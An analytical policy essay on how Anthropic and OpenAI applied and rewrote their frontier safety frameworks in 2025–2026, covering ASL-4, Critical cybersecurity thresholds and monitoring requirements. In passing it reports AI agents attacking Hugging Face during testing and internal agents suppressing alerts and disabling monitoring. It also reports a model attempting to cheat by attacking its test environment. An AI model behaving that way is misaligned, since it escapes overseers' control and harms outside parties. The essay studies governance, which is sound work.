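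A developer that must comply with its published framework is bound by a precautionary designation as firmly as by a finding only if the framework says so. Under a clause like Anthropic's 2025 default, failing to rule out that a model has reached the higher tier creates the same duties as finding that it has. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no such clause for High, and OpenAI never found that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that threshold. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it was not required to apply any of the High safeguards and had adopted them voluntarily.

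OpenAI would have found that argument awkward, because it had announced that the designation was "activating the associated safeguards" and told software developers that the framework "requires additional safeguards" for the model. A company that says this and omits one safeguard risks a charge of misleading the public, even if its framework doesn't strictly require that safeguard. OpenAI reduced that risk by disclosing the gap and its interpretation of the rule on launch day. A court would have to decide whether a developer can use a note to a system card to settle an ambiguity in its own framework.

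In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating. It has since acted against OpenAI over later events. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes its demand at the start of October for documents about cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The introduction to the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing models it knew its safeguards could not contain.

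The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the company has strengthened its safeguards since July. The suit also cites OpenAI's October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

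The July attack shows that the risk OpenAI had put off addressing was close. But because the attack came from experimental models under evaluation, it does not show that the safeguards missing in February would have prevented it. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

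### Readiness within a single tier

This launch allows a cleaner comparison than the biology cases because the model, the date and the tier are the same. OpenAI applied the two protections it had and concluded that the third, which it had not finished, was unnecessary. The weak form of the readiness thesis predicts this pattern. The main alternative explanation is that OpenAI saw misuse as the more immediate danger. That would explain why it built the misuse safeguards first, but not why it demanded less evidence before setting the other requirement aside.

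The third requirement could have slowed OpenAI's work on later models, because complying might have meant keeping its own engineers from using its best coding model on a large scale until it had better protection. Publishing a note about ambiguous wording brought it some bad press instead. Such a note is also hard to distinguish from a revision of the rule. OpenAI said it would make the meaning explicit in future versions of the framework, which amounts to announcing an amendment and relying on it before it is made. This is evidence for the strong form, though weaker than an open breach would be, because OpenAI's reading is possible and its view of the model's autonomy may have been correct.

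Defenders can point out that the unfinished protection did not stop OpenAI from making the designation. OpenAI regarded its three tests as insufficient to prove that the model was High, so it could have ordered more research first. Instead it accepted the tier, along with months of work and wrongly flagged customers, and chose to disclose the weakness of its internal monitoring. It also said it was accelerating work on that monitoring, which is what one would expect if the approaching requirement was having an effect.

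OpenAI had only partly built its High tier for cybersecurity when it applied the tier to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the designation took effect one safeguard at a time. The thesis as usually stated misses this case because it treats a tier as either built or unbuilt. A developer in this position can announce the higher tier in good faith while its most burdensome part is still open to interpretation, so an outsider can learn little from the tier's name about which protections are running.

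## Anthropic's unfinished fourth level and the 2026 rewrite of its policy

Unlike OpenAI, which had written down what its High tier for cybersecurity required, Anthropic never specified the requirements for ASL-4, the tier above the one it applied to Claude Opus 4. From May 2025 until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic had to show that each leading model did not need safeguards that it had not specified.

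### A promise to stay one tier ahead

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and each later level by the time it reached the one before. If a developer keeps such a promise, its precautionary default always refers to a tier it has already defined.

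Anthropic withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. In the changelog, Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into levels, so defining a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the same revision added a weapons threshold above the ASL-3 one, so Anthropic said more than before about which abilities would need further protection.

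Obsolete reported on the broken promise on the day of the launch. An Anthropic spokesperson told it that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite, although Anthropic's changelog dates the withdrawal to March 2025. After publication, the company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise was more specific, because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and had to be met before Anthropic trained ASL-3 models.

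Anthropic had therefore described the abilities that would call for the ASL-4 standards, but not the standards themselves. For the new weapons threshold, it wrote only that it expected to require the ASL-4 standards and planned to explain them in a future update. It never published that update, and in February 2026 it acknowledged that its higher levels were still "largely undefined".

### What Anthropic owed without an ASL-4

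If a model needs safeguards that Anthropic cannot implement immediately, the 2025 policy requires the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The first option is interim measures, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve.

Anthropic's examples include blocking certain answers, passing questions in one field to a less capable model, making its monitoring more sensitive, and moving the weights to an isolated network. If several measures are safe enough, Anthropic picks the one that changes the least for customers. If none is, it has to replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem is theft, delete the weights. It also has to pause the training of any model that is at least as capable until the security standard is in place. Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps only rarely.

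The policy's fallback covers ASL-3 but not ASL-4. It is hard to extend because an interim measure has to provide the same assurance as the standard it temporarily replaces, and ASL-4 had no standard.

Other passages fill the gap. Anthropic may deploy a model under ASL-3 only after confirming that the model is far enough from the next thresholds. It assesses those thresholds by the same procedure as the lower ones, including the default. It must also describe the safeguards for a threshold before it trains or deploys any model that reaches that threshold. Read together, these passages mean that Anthropic would have had to hold back any model it could not clear until it had written ASL-4 and met it.

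Anthropic probably had some room for compromise on misuse, since it could have blocked most advanced biology for ordinary users and called that an interim measure. Theft was the harder problem, because the ASL-4 security standard was supposed to stop states from stealing the model weights, and no quick measure does that.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, understood the old policy in much the same way. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. The undefined tier was therefore the most burdensome in the policy, and the readiness thesis predicts that Anthropic would try hard to stay out of it.

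### Ruling out the next thresholds

Anthropic had to rule out two thresholds for each new model. CBRN-4, the weapons threshold, is reached when a model could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. In practice, Anthropic asked whether a model could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. AI R&D-4, the lower of the two research thresholds, is reached when a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher.

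Despite its number, AI R&D-4 required only the ASL-3 security standard and the written case about misaligned goals, which Anthropic calls an "affirmative case". It did not require ASL-4 safeguards. Only CBRN-4 and a still higher research threshold, AI R&D-5, led to that undefined tier.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and determined that it crossed neither the AI R&D-4 nor the CBRN-4 threshold. Anthropic added a caveat, repeated the following February, that AI R&D-4 was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) ridiculed this caveat. It also complained about how high the weapons threshold was, since a model could give a state programme significant help and stay below CBRN-4 as long as it did not lift that programme into the first rank. That is a fair reading of the definition. A high threshold is easier to rule out, but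 models below it could still pose a wide range of dangers that ASL-3 was not designed for.

The CBRN-4 rule-out seems to have depended mostly on a text-based uplift trial, in which the model came very close to the relevant mark. Such a trial is a weak guide to this threshold. It can show that people write better plans with a model's help, but a state programme has laboratories and years of time, and nobody can recruit a world-class bioweapons team as a comparison group. Anthropic described similar limits in its biology testing in general, writing that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, and that laboratory trials took so long that it had more powerful models by the time they ended.

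The evidence on AI research was even thinner for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, scoring too high for them to rule anything out. Anthropic therefore relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on LessWrong, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task in an experimental setup. Anthropic had set its threshold for that task at 100-fold and associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

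Surveying staff is a defensible method, because the threshold is about the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, and people who do that work with the model every day are well placed to judge. But the sample was small. Even if all 16 had answered no, the result would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. The respondents also work for the company that would have to act on a yes.

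The 2025 policy requires tests that provide strong evidence that a model lacks the necessary skills. If most of the tests can no longer distinguish models that have those skills from models that don't, and the conclusion depends on a survey, then Anthropic arguably failed to provide that evidence for AI R&D-4, and the default should have applied. Anthropic instead announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold.

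That conclusion may well have been right. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows system cards closely, thought Anthropic was correct to release the model under ASL-3, but complained in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the model's system card, that the company was now relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He considered every other developer's system worse. In the second part of the review, he warned that the process was not on track to get the right answer reliably for the next major model, Opus 5. His approval of this release and his warning about the next are compatible, because a method can give the right answer while a model is still some way below the threshold and fail when a model gets closer.

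### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic supplemented the survey with a sabotage risk report. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5 in capability. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by a model, inside Anthropic or elsewhere, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the first report under this promise, published on 10 February 2026 and more than 50 pages long, Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". The report did not cover harm that people deliberately cause with the model.

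Anthropic said it was writing these reports to the AI R&D-4 standard to avoid relying on difficult and subjective assessments of capability. This comes close to meeting the higher standard without deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had both things AI R&D-4 required. The ASL-3 security standard had been in force since May 2025, and the report served as the affirmative case.

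Anthropic stated that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, then voluntarily did what the policy would have required if it had been unable to reach that finding. This was still not a precautionary designation in the usual sense. Stating that the model was below the threshold had some practical value for the company, because treating it as having reached AI R&D-4 would have required showing that it was well below AI R&D-5, the threshold that led to the undefined ASL-4.

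A voluntary promise is also easier to adjust. The changelog to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records that on 10 February the company changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in its description of the promise. No board had to approve this small edit, which Anthropic said matched the original wording.

The reports give defenders of such clauses one of their better examples. Anthropic had worked on a pilot report on Opus 4 in the summer of 2025 and finished it in late October, the month before Opus 4.5 came out. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the pilot was "not currently load-bearing", because Opus 4 was below the threshold, but that it reflected the kind of argument the company expected to need for future models. Anthropic had METR and an internal team review the pilot. A company has little commercial reason to publish a long document on how its own product might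 sabotage it, so Anthropic probably did this work because the requirement was approaching.

But the rehearsal also meant that the higher standard was ready when Anthropic adopted it. The company treated the two thresholds differently, as the weak form of the readiness thesis predicts. Doubt alone led it to meet the higher standard for AI R&D-4, where the extra safeguard was a report it already knew how to write. It stayed with ASL-3 for CBRN-4, where the extra safeguards were undefined and protection against states might have taken years. Mowshowitz noted that no ASL-4 protections were in place apart from the promised sabotage report.

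Anthropic may have been more certain about weapons than about research. But if the uplift trial was as close as it seems to have been, the difference in certainty was probably too small to fully explain why the company treated the two differently.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the name ASL-3 for existing protections but stops defining numbered tiers for future models. Anthropic says a fixed list of controls for future capabilities had proved too rigid, so the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make.

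| Danger | Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan in 3.0 | Its recommendation to the industry in 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon, made by people with basic training | ASL-3 | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more dangerous |
| Weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, made by expert-backed teams | No exact counterpart; help to state programmes required ASL-4, undefined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses, plus advice to policymakers | The same kind of argument, holding against well-resourced attackers |
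| Sabotage by an AI system | Affirmative case at AI R&D-4 | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in regular reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry it out |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | At least ASL-4 security; affirmative case expected | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, externally reviewed reports | Protection from top-tier states and from the company's own insiders |

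The change is largest in the second row. For this danger, Anthropic now recommends that the industry meet roughly level 4 on the scale of model-weight security published by RAND, a research organisation. Williams and Freund note that this level, which is meant to stop state-level thieves, corresponds to the old ASL-4 security standard and now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic can meet its own plan largely by extending protections it already runs.

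Version 3.0 also drops the general promise to act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever Anthropic could not rule that out. The promise partly survives in the sabotage row, where the threshold is reached as soon as sabotage with catastrophic consequences is "plausible". That definition already covers uncertain cases, so it needs no separate default. But when such sabotage is merely plausible, Anthropic commits only to describing the situation in its reports.

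By 24 February, Anthropic's policy no longer included AI R&D-4, the threshold the company had found hard to rule out on 10 February. The new research threshold, roughly the old AI R&D-5, is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer commits to an affirmative case, though its reports may include some of the same analysis.

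That was probably less bad than it looks. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, before Opus 4 was released, so he wasn't reacting to the results for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also kept asking the old question in its first report under the new policy, where, as METR describes it, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers.

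### The new pledge to delay

Anthropic promised in its old policy not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the new one, it promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that reaches the research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The pledge lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
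- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections match theirs.

A third commitment is to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, but it includes no promise to delay. None of the three commitments requires a delay on the grounds that a model has reached a weapons threshold.

The 2026 rewrite reversed the burden of proof. In 2025, doubt about its own model was enough to bind Anthropic to the higher tier. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to delay only if it is confident about other companies' models or safeguards, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to judge. Neither condition is likely to hold when many developers are competing.

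Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the old threat of a halt. The roadmap lists goals that the company describes as ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and those internal models that pose significant additional risk. In each report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

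### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic credited its old policy with the ASL-3 classifiers and said it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs". Karnofsky, writing from inside the company, says the classifiers affected production systems and the partners that host the models, and that many of the people involved had other priorities. He believes they cooperated because of the public goal, and that Anthropic's models would not otherwise have become as resistant to jailbreaks. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

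Karnofsky writes that the urgency had gone when Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4, because the goals were "daunting and abstract". The company could gamble on long shots, or improve its security bit by bit and hope that it would not have to meet the requirement soon. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be secure against states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or coming close to it.

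This counts against the argument that a default works by making companies build safeguards early. The clause led Anthropic to produce an ASL-3 standard, which was achievable, but not an ASL-4 standard, even though the company had at least a year's notice that the tier was coming.

Anthropic also doubts that a single company can build some of these safeguards. It cites RAND's judgment that level 5, the highest on RAND's security scale, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. This judgment supports Anthropic's general doubt better than it supports doubt about the old ASL-4 standard, which was closer to level 4.

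Two further reasons concern other developers and governments. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence on safety. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity" where it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, a large randomised trial had still not produced compelling evidence of high risk. He expected that a company pausing on such evidence would appear to be raising a false alarm.

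The most revealing evidence for the readiness thesis is Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's own judgment. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be strong enough in time. He does not think Anthropic decided unreasonably. But he was close to the decisions and is defending the company, and even he confirms that the burden of building missing safeguards influenced the assessment of whether a model needed them.

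The illustrative calculation helps explain why the rewrite came before any test had failed. A developer that would rather revise its rule than comply compares the cost of revising now, r, with the cost of testing first and revising only if the tests fail, e + (1 − q)r. Revising now costs less when r is below e/q. That limit is about 8.3 with the earlier figures of e = 5 and q = 0.6, but it rises to 40 if tests cost 10 and reassure only a quarter of the time. A developer with r = 30 would therefore test first under the earlier figures, at a cost of 17. Under the later ones, testing first would cost 32.5, so it would rewrite at once. Anthropic's tests became more costly and less reassuring during 2025.

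Anthropic says it also considered defining ASL-4 so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that harder to detect than an open rewrite. The plan Anthropic adopted for the more dangerous weapons requires little beyond extended ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic published the more demanding standard next to it, so anyone can see how the two differ.

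### Critics and defenders of the rewrite

Much of the dispute was about whether Anthropic had promised anything. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said that the policy bound the company in advance and that outsiders should hold it to the policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), Anthropic itself had described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

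Karnofsky answers that the policy always had an escape clause for a race with careless rivals, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. Williams and Freund found that the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" in the policy's first version. Anthropic broadened it in the second. So the promise employees described early on was firmer than the one Anthropic withdrew in 2026.

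Another commenter said that people had relied on the promise when they chose their careers. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Others objected that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich and were in no position to judge whether a pause would help the world.

Williams and Freund began as critics and ended up cautiously in favour of the rewrite. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last. They suggest it could also have, for example, committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve releases above a certain level of capability, neither of which would have been very expensive. They hope that other developers will adopt similar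 reports and roadmaps, but worry that some may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They note that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work.

They describe the old policy as starting from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not follow, and the new one as starting from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will raise if rivals do, or if it is clearly ahead. The firmest commitment left is to maintain protections that are already running. The written policy has come to resemble the practice described in the readiness thesis.

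This is the best evidence among the cases so far for the strong form of the thesis. Anthropic faced a clause that would have imposed a very heavy burden, and it removed the clause before it could apply. Its argument that pausing alone would achieve little is a serious one. But the strong form is a prediction about what a developer does when the safeguards are missing, so it holds here whether Anthropic acted from self-interest or from a sincere view about risk. The case cannot show what Anthropic would have done if a model had clearly crossed CBRN-4 while the old policy was in force.

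### CB-1, CB-2 and the later versions

The new policy's two weapons thresholds were soon called CB-1, for known types of weapon, and CB-2, for novel ones. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

*Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0, reports that the model likely crossed the CB-1 threshold. It reports that the model could supply specific, actionable information that might save even experts a good deal of time. It also describes Anthropic as putting less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on the overall level of risk, which the company still considered low. Under the old policy, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. With Mythos Preview, it came closer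 to finding that a model had crossed a threshold, and that finding required it to keep safeguards that had been running for almost a year.

The CB-2 determination is less clear-cut. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. In the February wording, that threshold concerns significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, given to threat actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. The two descriptions differ mainly in the scale of the damage and the novelty of the weapon, which are hard to test without designing such a weapon.

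Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold two weeks earlier, in version 3.3 of 26 May. It published a marked-up text, so outsiders can judge whether the new wording is harder to meet. The timing resembles that of May 2025, when Anthropic changed its security standard just before Opus 4.

There is less reason to suspect this negative finding than the CBRN-4 rule-outs. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic is committed to extending ASL-3-grade protections to a wider set of uses, but not to pausing, so it loses much less by admitting this. Karnofsky expected this effect, arguing that Risk Reports would be more honest if their conclusions didn't trigger drastic consequences. An admission would still embarrass Anthropic, which would have to explain in a Risk Report whether it met its own security recommendation.

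The other revisions since February are smaller. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that the research threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity, which could rise a lot without doubling that pace. Version 3.2, of 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which partly answers the complaint about self-assessment. Anthropic also reported in April that it had met two Roadmap goals, which were to launch its ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report on data retention. Neither yet shows whether the company will finish something difficult because of the Roadmap.

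A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by not teaching it the dangerous skill. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, on the system card for the model Anthropic released in July 2026, describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many tests but weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If he is right, Anthropic gave up some capability that certain customers would have wanted, without announcing a higher tier. Version 3.0 did not require this, so Anthropic may have held back as much to avoid the expense of running safeguards on a cheaper model as because of any threshold.

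## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical level, August to September 2026

Anthropic removed its undefined tier before it had to apply it to any model. Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra belonged in an undefined tier of its own, Critical for cybersecurity. Critical is one level above High, the tier OpenAI had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out what the safeguards should be. OpenAI stopped part of its work, continued the rest, and began releasing Astra 27 days after the announcement.

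It is hard to say how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during testing in July, and the company was already tightening its research systems when the Astra results came in. Some of the August delays would have happened without any framework.

### A halt that ends with a written standard

OpenAI counts a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

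On its own, the rule would let OpenAI resume training once it has specified the safeguards, even if it has built none of them. A separate passage closes most of that gap. It requires additional safeguards for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, whether or not the company plans a release, and those safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

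A halt would stop all of the OpenAI researchers' work at once. If the rule instead requires safeguards, OpenAI can comply one job at a time, letting a well-protected test continue while an unprotected training run waits.

How much the halt burdens OpenAI depends on how demanding a standard it sets for itself. It could write a modest one in a few days, while a serious one might give it the same trouble that Anthropic had with ASL-4. In the framework's table of thresholds, the High safeguards refer to an appendix on what meets the High standard, but the Critical rows have no such reference. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and an update would have been the natural place to add the missing standard.

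### From the first doubt to the release

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, is the fullest account of these weeks. OpenAI also posted about Astra on 7 August, 1 September and 3 September. Much of the work OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

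| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
| Start date not given | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, in the September account |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Tests of Astra |
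| 18 August | Reported the two-week pause, with its largest planned training run still on hold and many Astra workloads still stopped | Both the attack and the tests |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Found that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release | Further tests |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards judged sufficient |

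In its post of 7 August, OpenAI said it had reached its first conclusion the night before, after test results came in over the previous few days. It had found GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to be High but not Critical.

By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

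OpenAI found the threshold met, though a company that wanted to avoid that finding could have disputed this evidence. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and to flaws of all severity levels, while OpenAI's published examples concern browsers and one operating system. In July 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out High.

### Which delays the framework caused

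The dates of the two-week pause suggest that the Hugging Face attack prompted it, although it looks at first like the clearest effect of the Critical rule. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause had begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Some staff may already have seen early results, but the announced finding did not start the pause. OpenAI later said that the pause came directly after the attack and that it had used the time to harden its training systems.

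Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that week that the company was also "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's explanations differ somewhat. Its August post gives both the attack and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for urgency. The same day, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI faces investigations into the attack by its own agents, so it has some reason to present its response as part of a longer plan.

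OpenAI separated the two causes most clearly in describing its monitoring. It now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the 7 August finding, it extended this monitoring to every other internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also cited the finding as its reason for requiring the strictest security for Astra workloads, though it applied the same level to all its other cybersecurity work.

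So the framework is probably why OpenAI paused the Astra workloads that would have met the general rules adopted after the attack but failed the stricter ones. OpenAI has not said how many there were. On 18 August it wrote only that a "significant number" of workloads remained paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. If OpenAI monitored everything and had a fixed supply of computing power, it could do about a sixth less work. That is a real burden, but most of it comes from the general rule for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level. The framework adds only the monitoring of additional uses of Astra.

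The release was also late. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and quoted a White House official as saying OpenAI had shared its plans to delay the release. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so the length of the delay is unknown. If it had planned to release Astra after 7 August, the delay was at most 27 days, and OpenAI would have needed part of that time for its response to Hugging Face anyway.

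The longest-lasting burden may come after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all external use of Astra with tools, checking for harmful actions by the model, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI had listed this kind of protection among the safeguards required for Critical capabilities. It also warned customers that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Unlike a delay of a few weeks, these burdens continue for as long as OpenAI sells the model with the same protections.

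The longest pause was on OpenAI's largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, which the company kept on hold until 28 August. It wanted a more secure training environment and more evidence that the models would behave as intended. A successor to Astra would almost certainly count as a model forecast to reach Critical, so the framework required safeguards before such a run. The Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI the same reason to wait, so it is unclear whether the framework caused the pause.

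### Development narrowed but did not stop

OpenAI did not halt all development. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and some work on Astra already met the new requirements. Forlini reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared OpenAI with Anthropic and concluded that "neither is stopping".

The restrictions were still serious for the researchers concerned. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people would not be able to continue their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so work aimed only at making the models more capable probably waited longest.

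This approach follows the passage on safeguards during development, which OpenAI can apply job by job, and does not look like the halt in the table. OpenAI therefore used its precautionary practice selectively, as it had in February. It treated doubt about Astra as enough to require more safeguards, but not enough to stop development until a Critical standard existed.

OpenAI had little left to halt when it found that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had restarted the largest run four days earlier, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It announced the finding in the same post as its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient. By its own account, there was never a time when it both knew it had a Critical model and lacked the safeguards for one.

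As critics of these clauses would expect, OpenAI said Astra might be Critical while the safeguards were unfinished, and settled the question once a Critical finding no longer threatened the release. But the tests took time, and OpenAI ran them during the same weeks it was building the safeguards. If OpenAI had only wanted to avoid a halt, it could have kept saying that it could not rule out Critical, as it had with High.

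### Looking for the Critical standard

The framework calls for OpenAI to specify a Critical standard but does not clearly require it to publish one. The closest thing to a published version is a passage in the 1 September post on the safeguards required for Critical capabilities. In it, OpenAI sets two aims: the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out the attacks that define the threshold, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

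Under its own procedure for choosing safeguards, OpenAI is supposed to identify a way of measuring how well each safeguard works and a level it has to reach. The September post contains results but no such levels. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

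Those are large improvements over the previous model, but safeguards can be better than a High model's and still not be good enough for a Critical one. An outsider cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85 per cent would have delayed the release, though OpenAI may have set the required levels internally.

The requirements OpenAI described on 18 August are more concrete. They include stronger isolation of research workloads and an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the most serious type of alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI describes the security rules for Astra as its strictest, but not as a Critical standard.

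The halt rule also requires a standard for security controls, which protect the model from theft. OpenAI mentioned encryption and stronger protection of the model weights, but in these posts it did not say which attackers the measures should stop. Anthropic's old policy had at least made clear that ASL-4 security was supposed to stop states.

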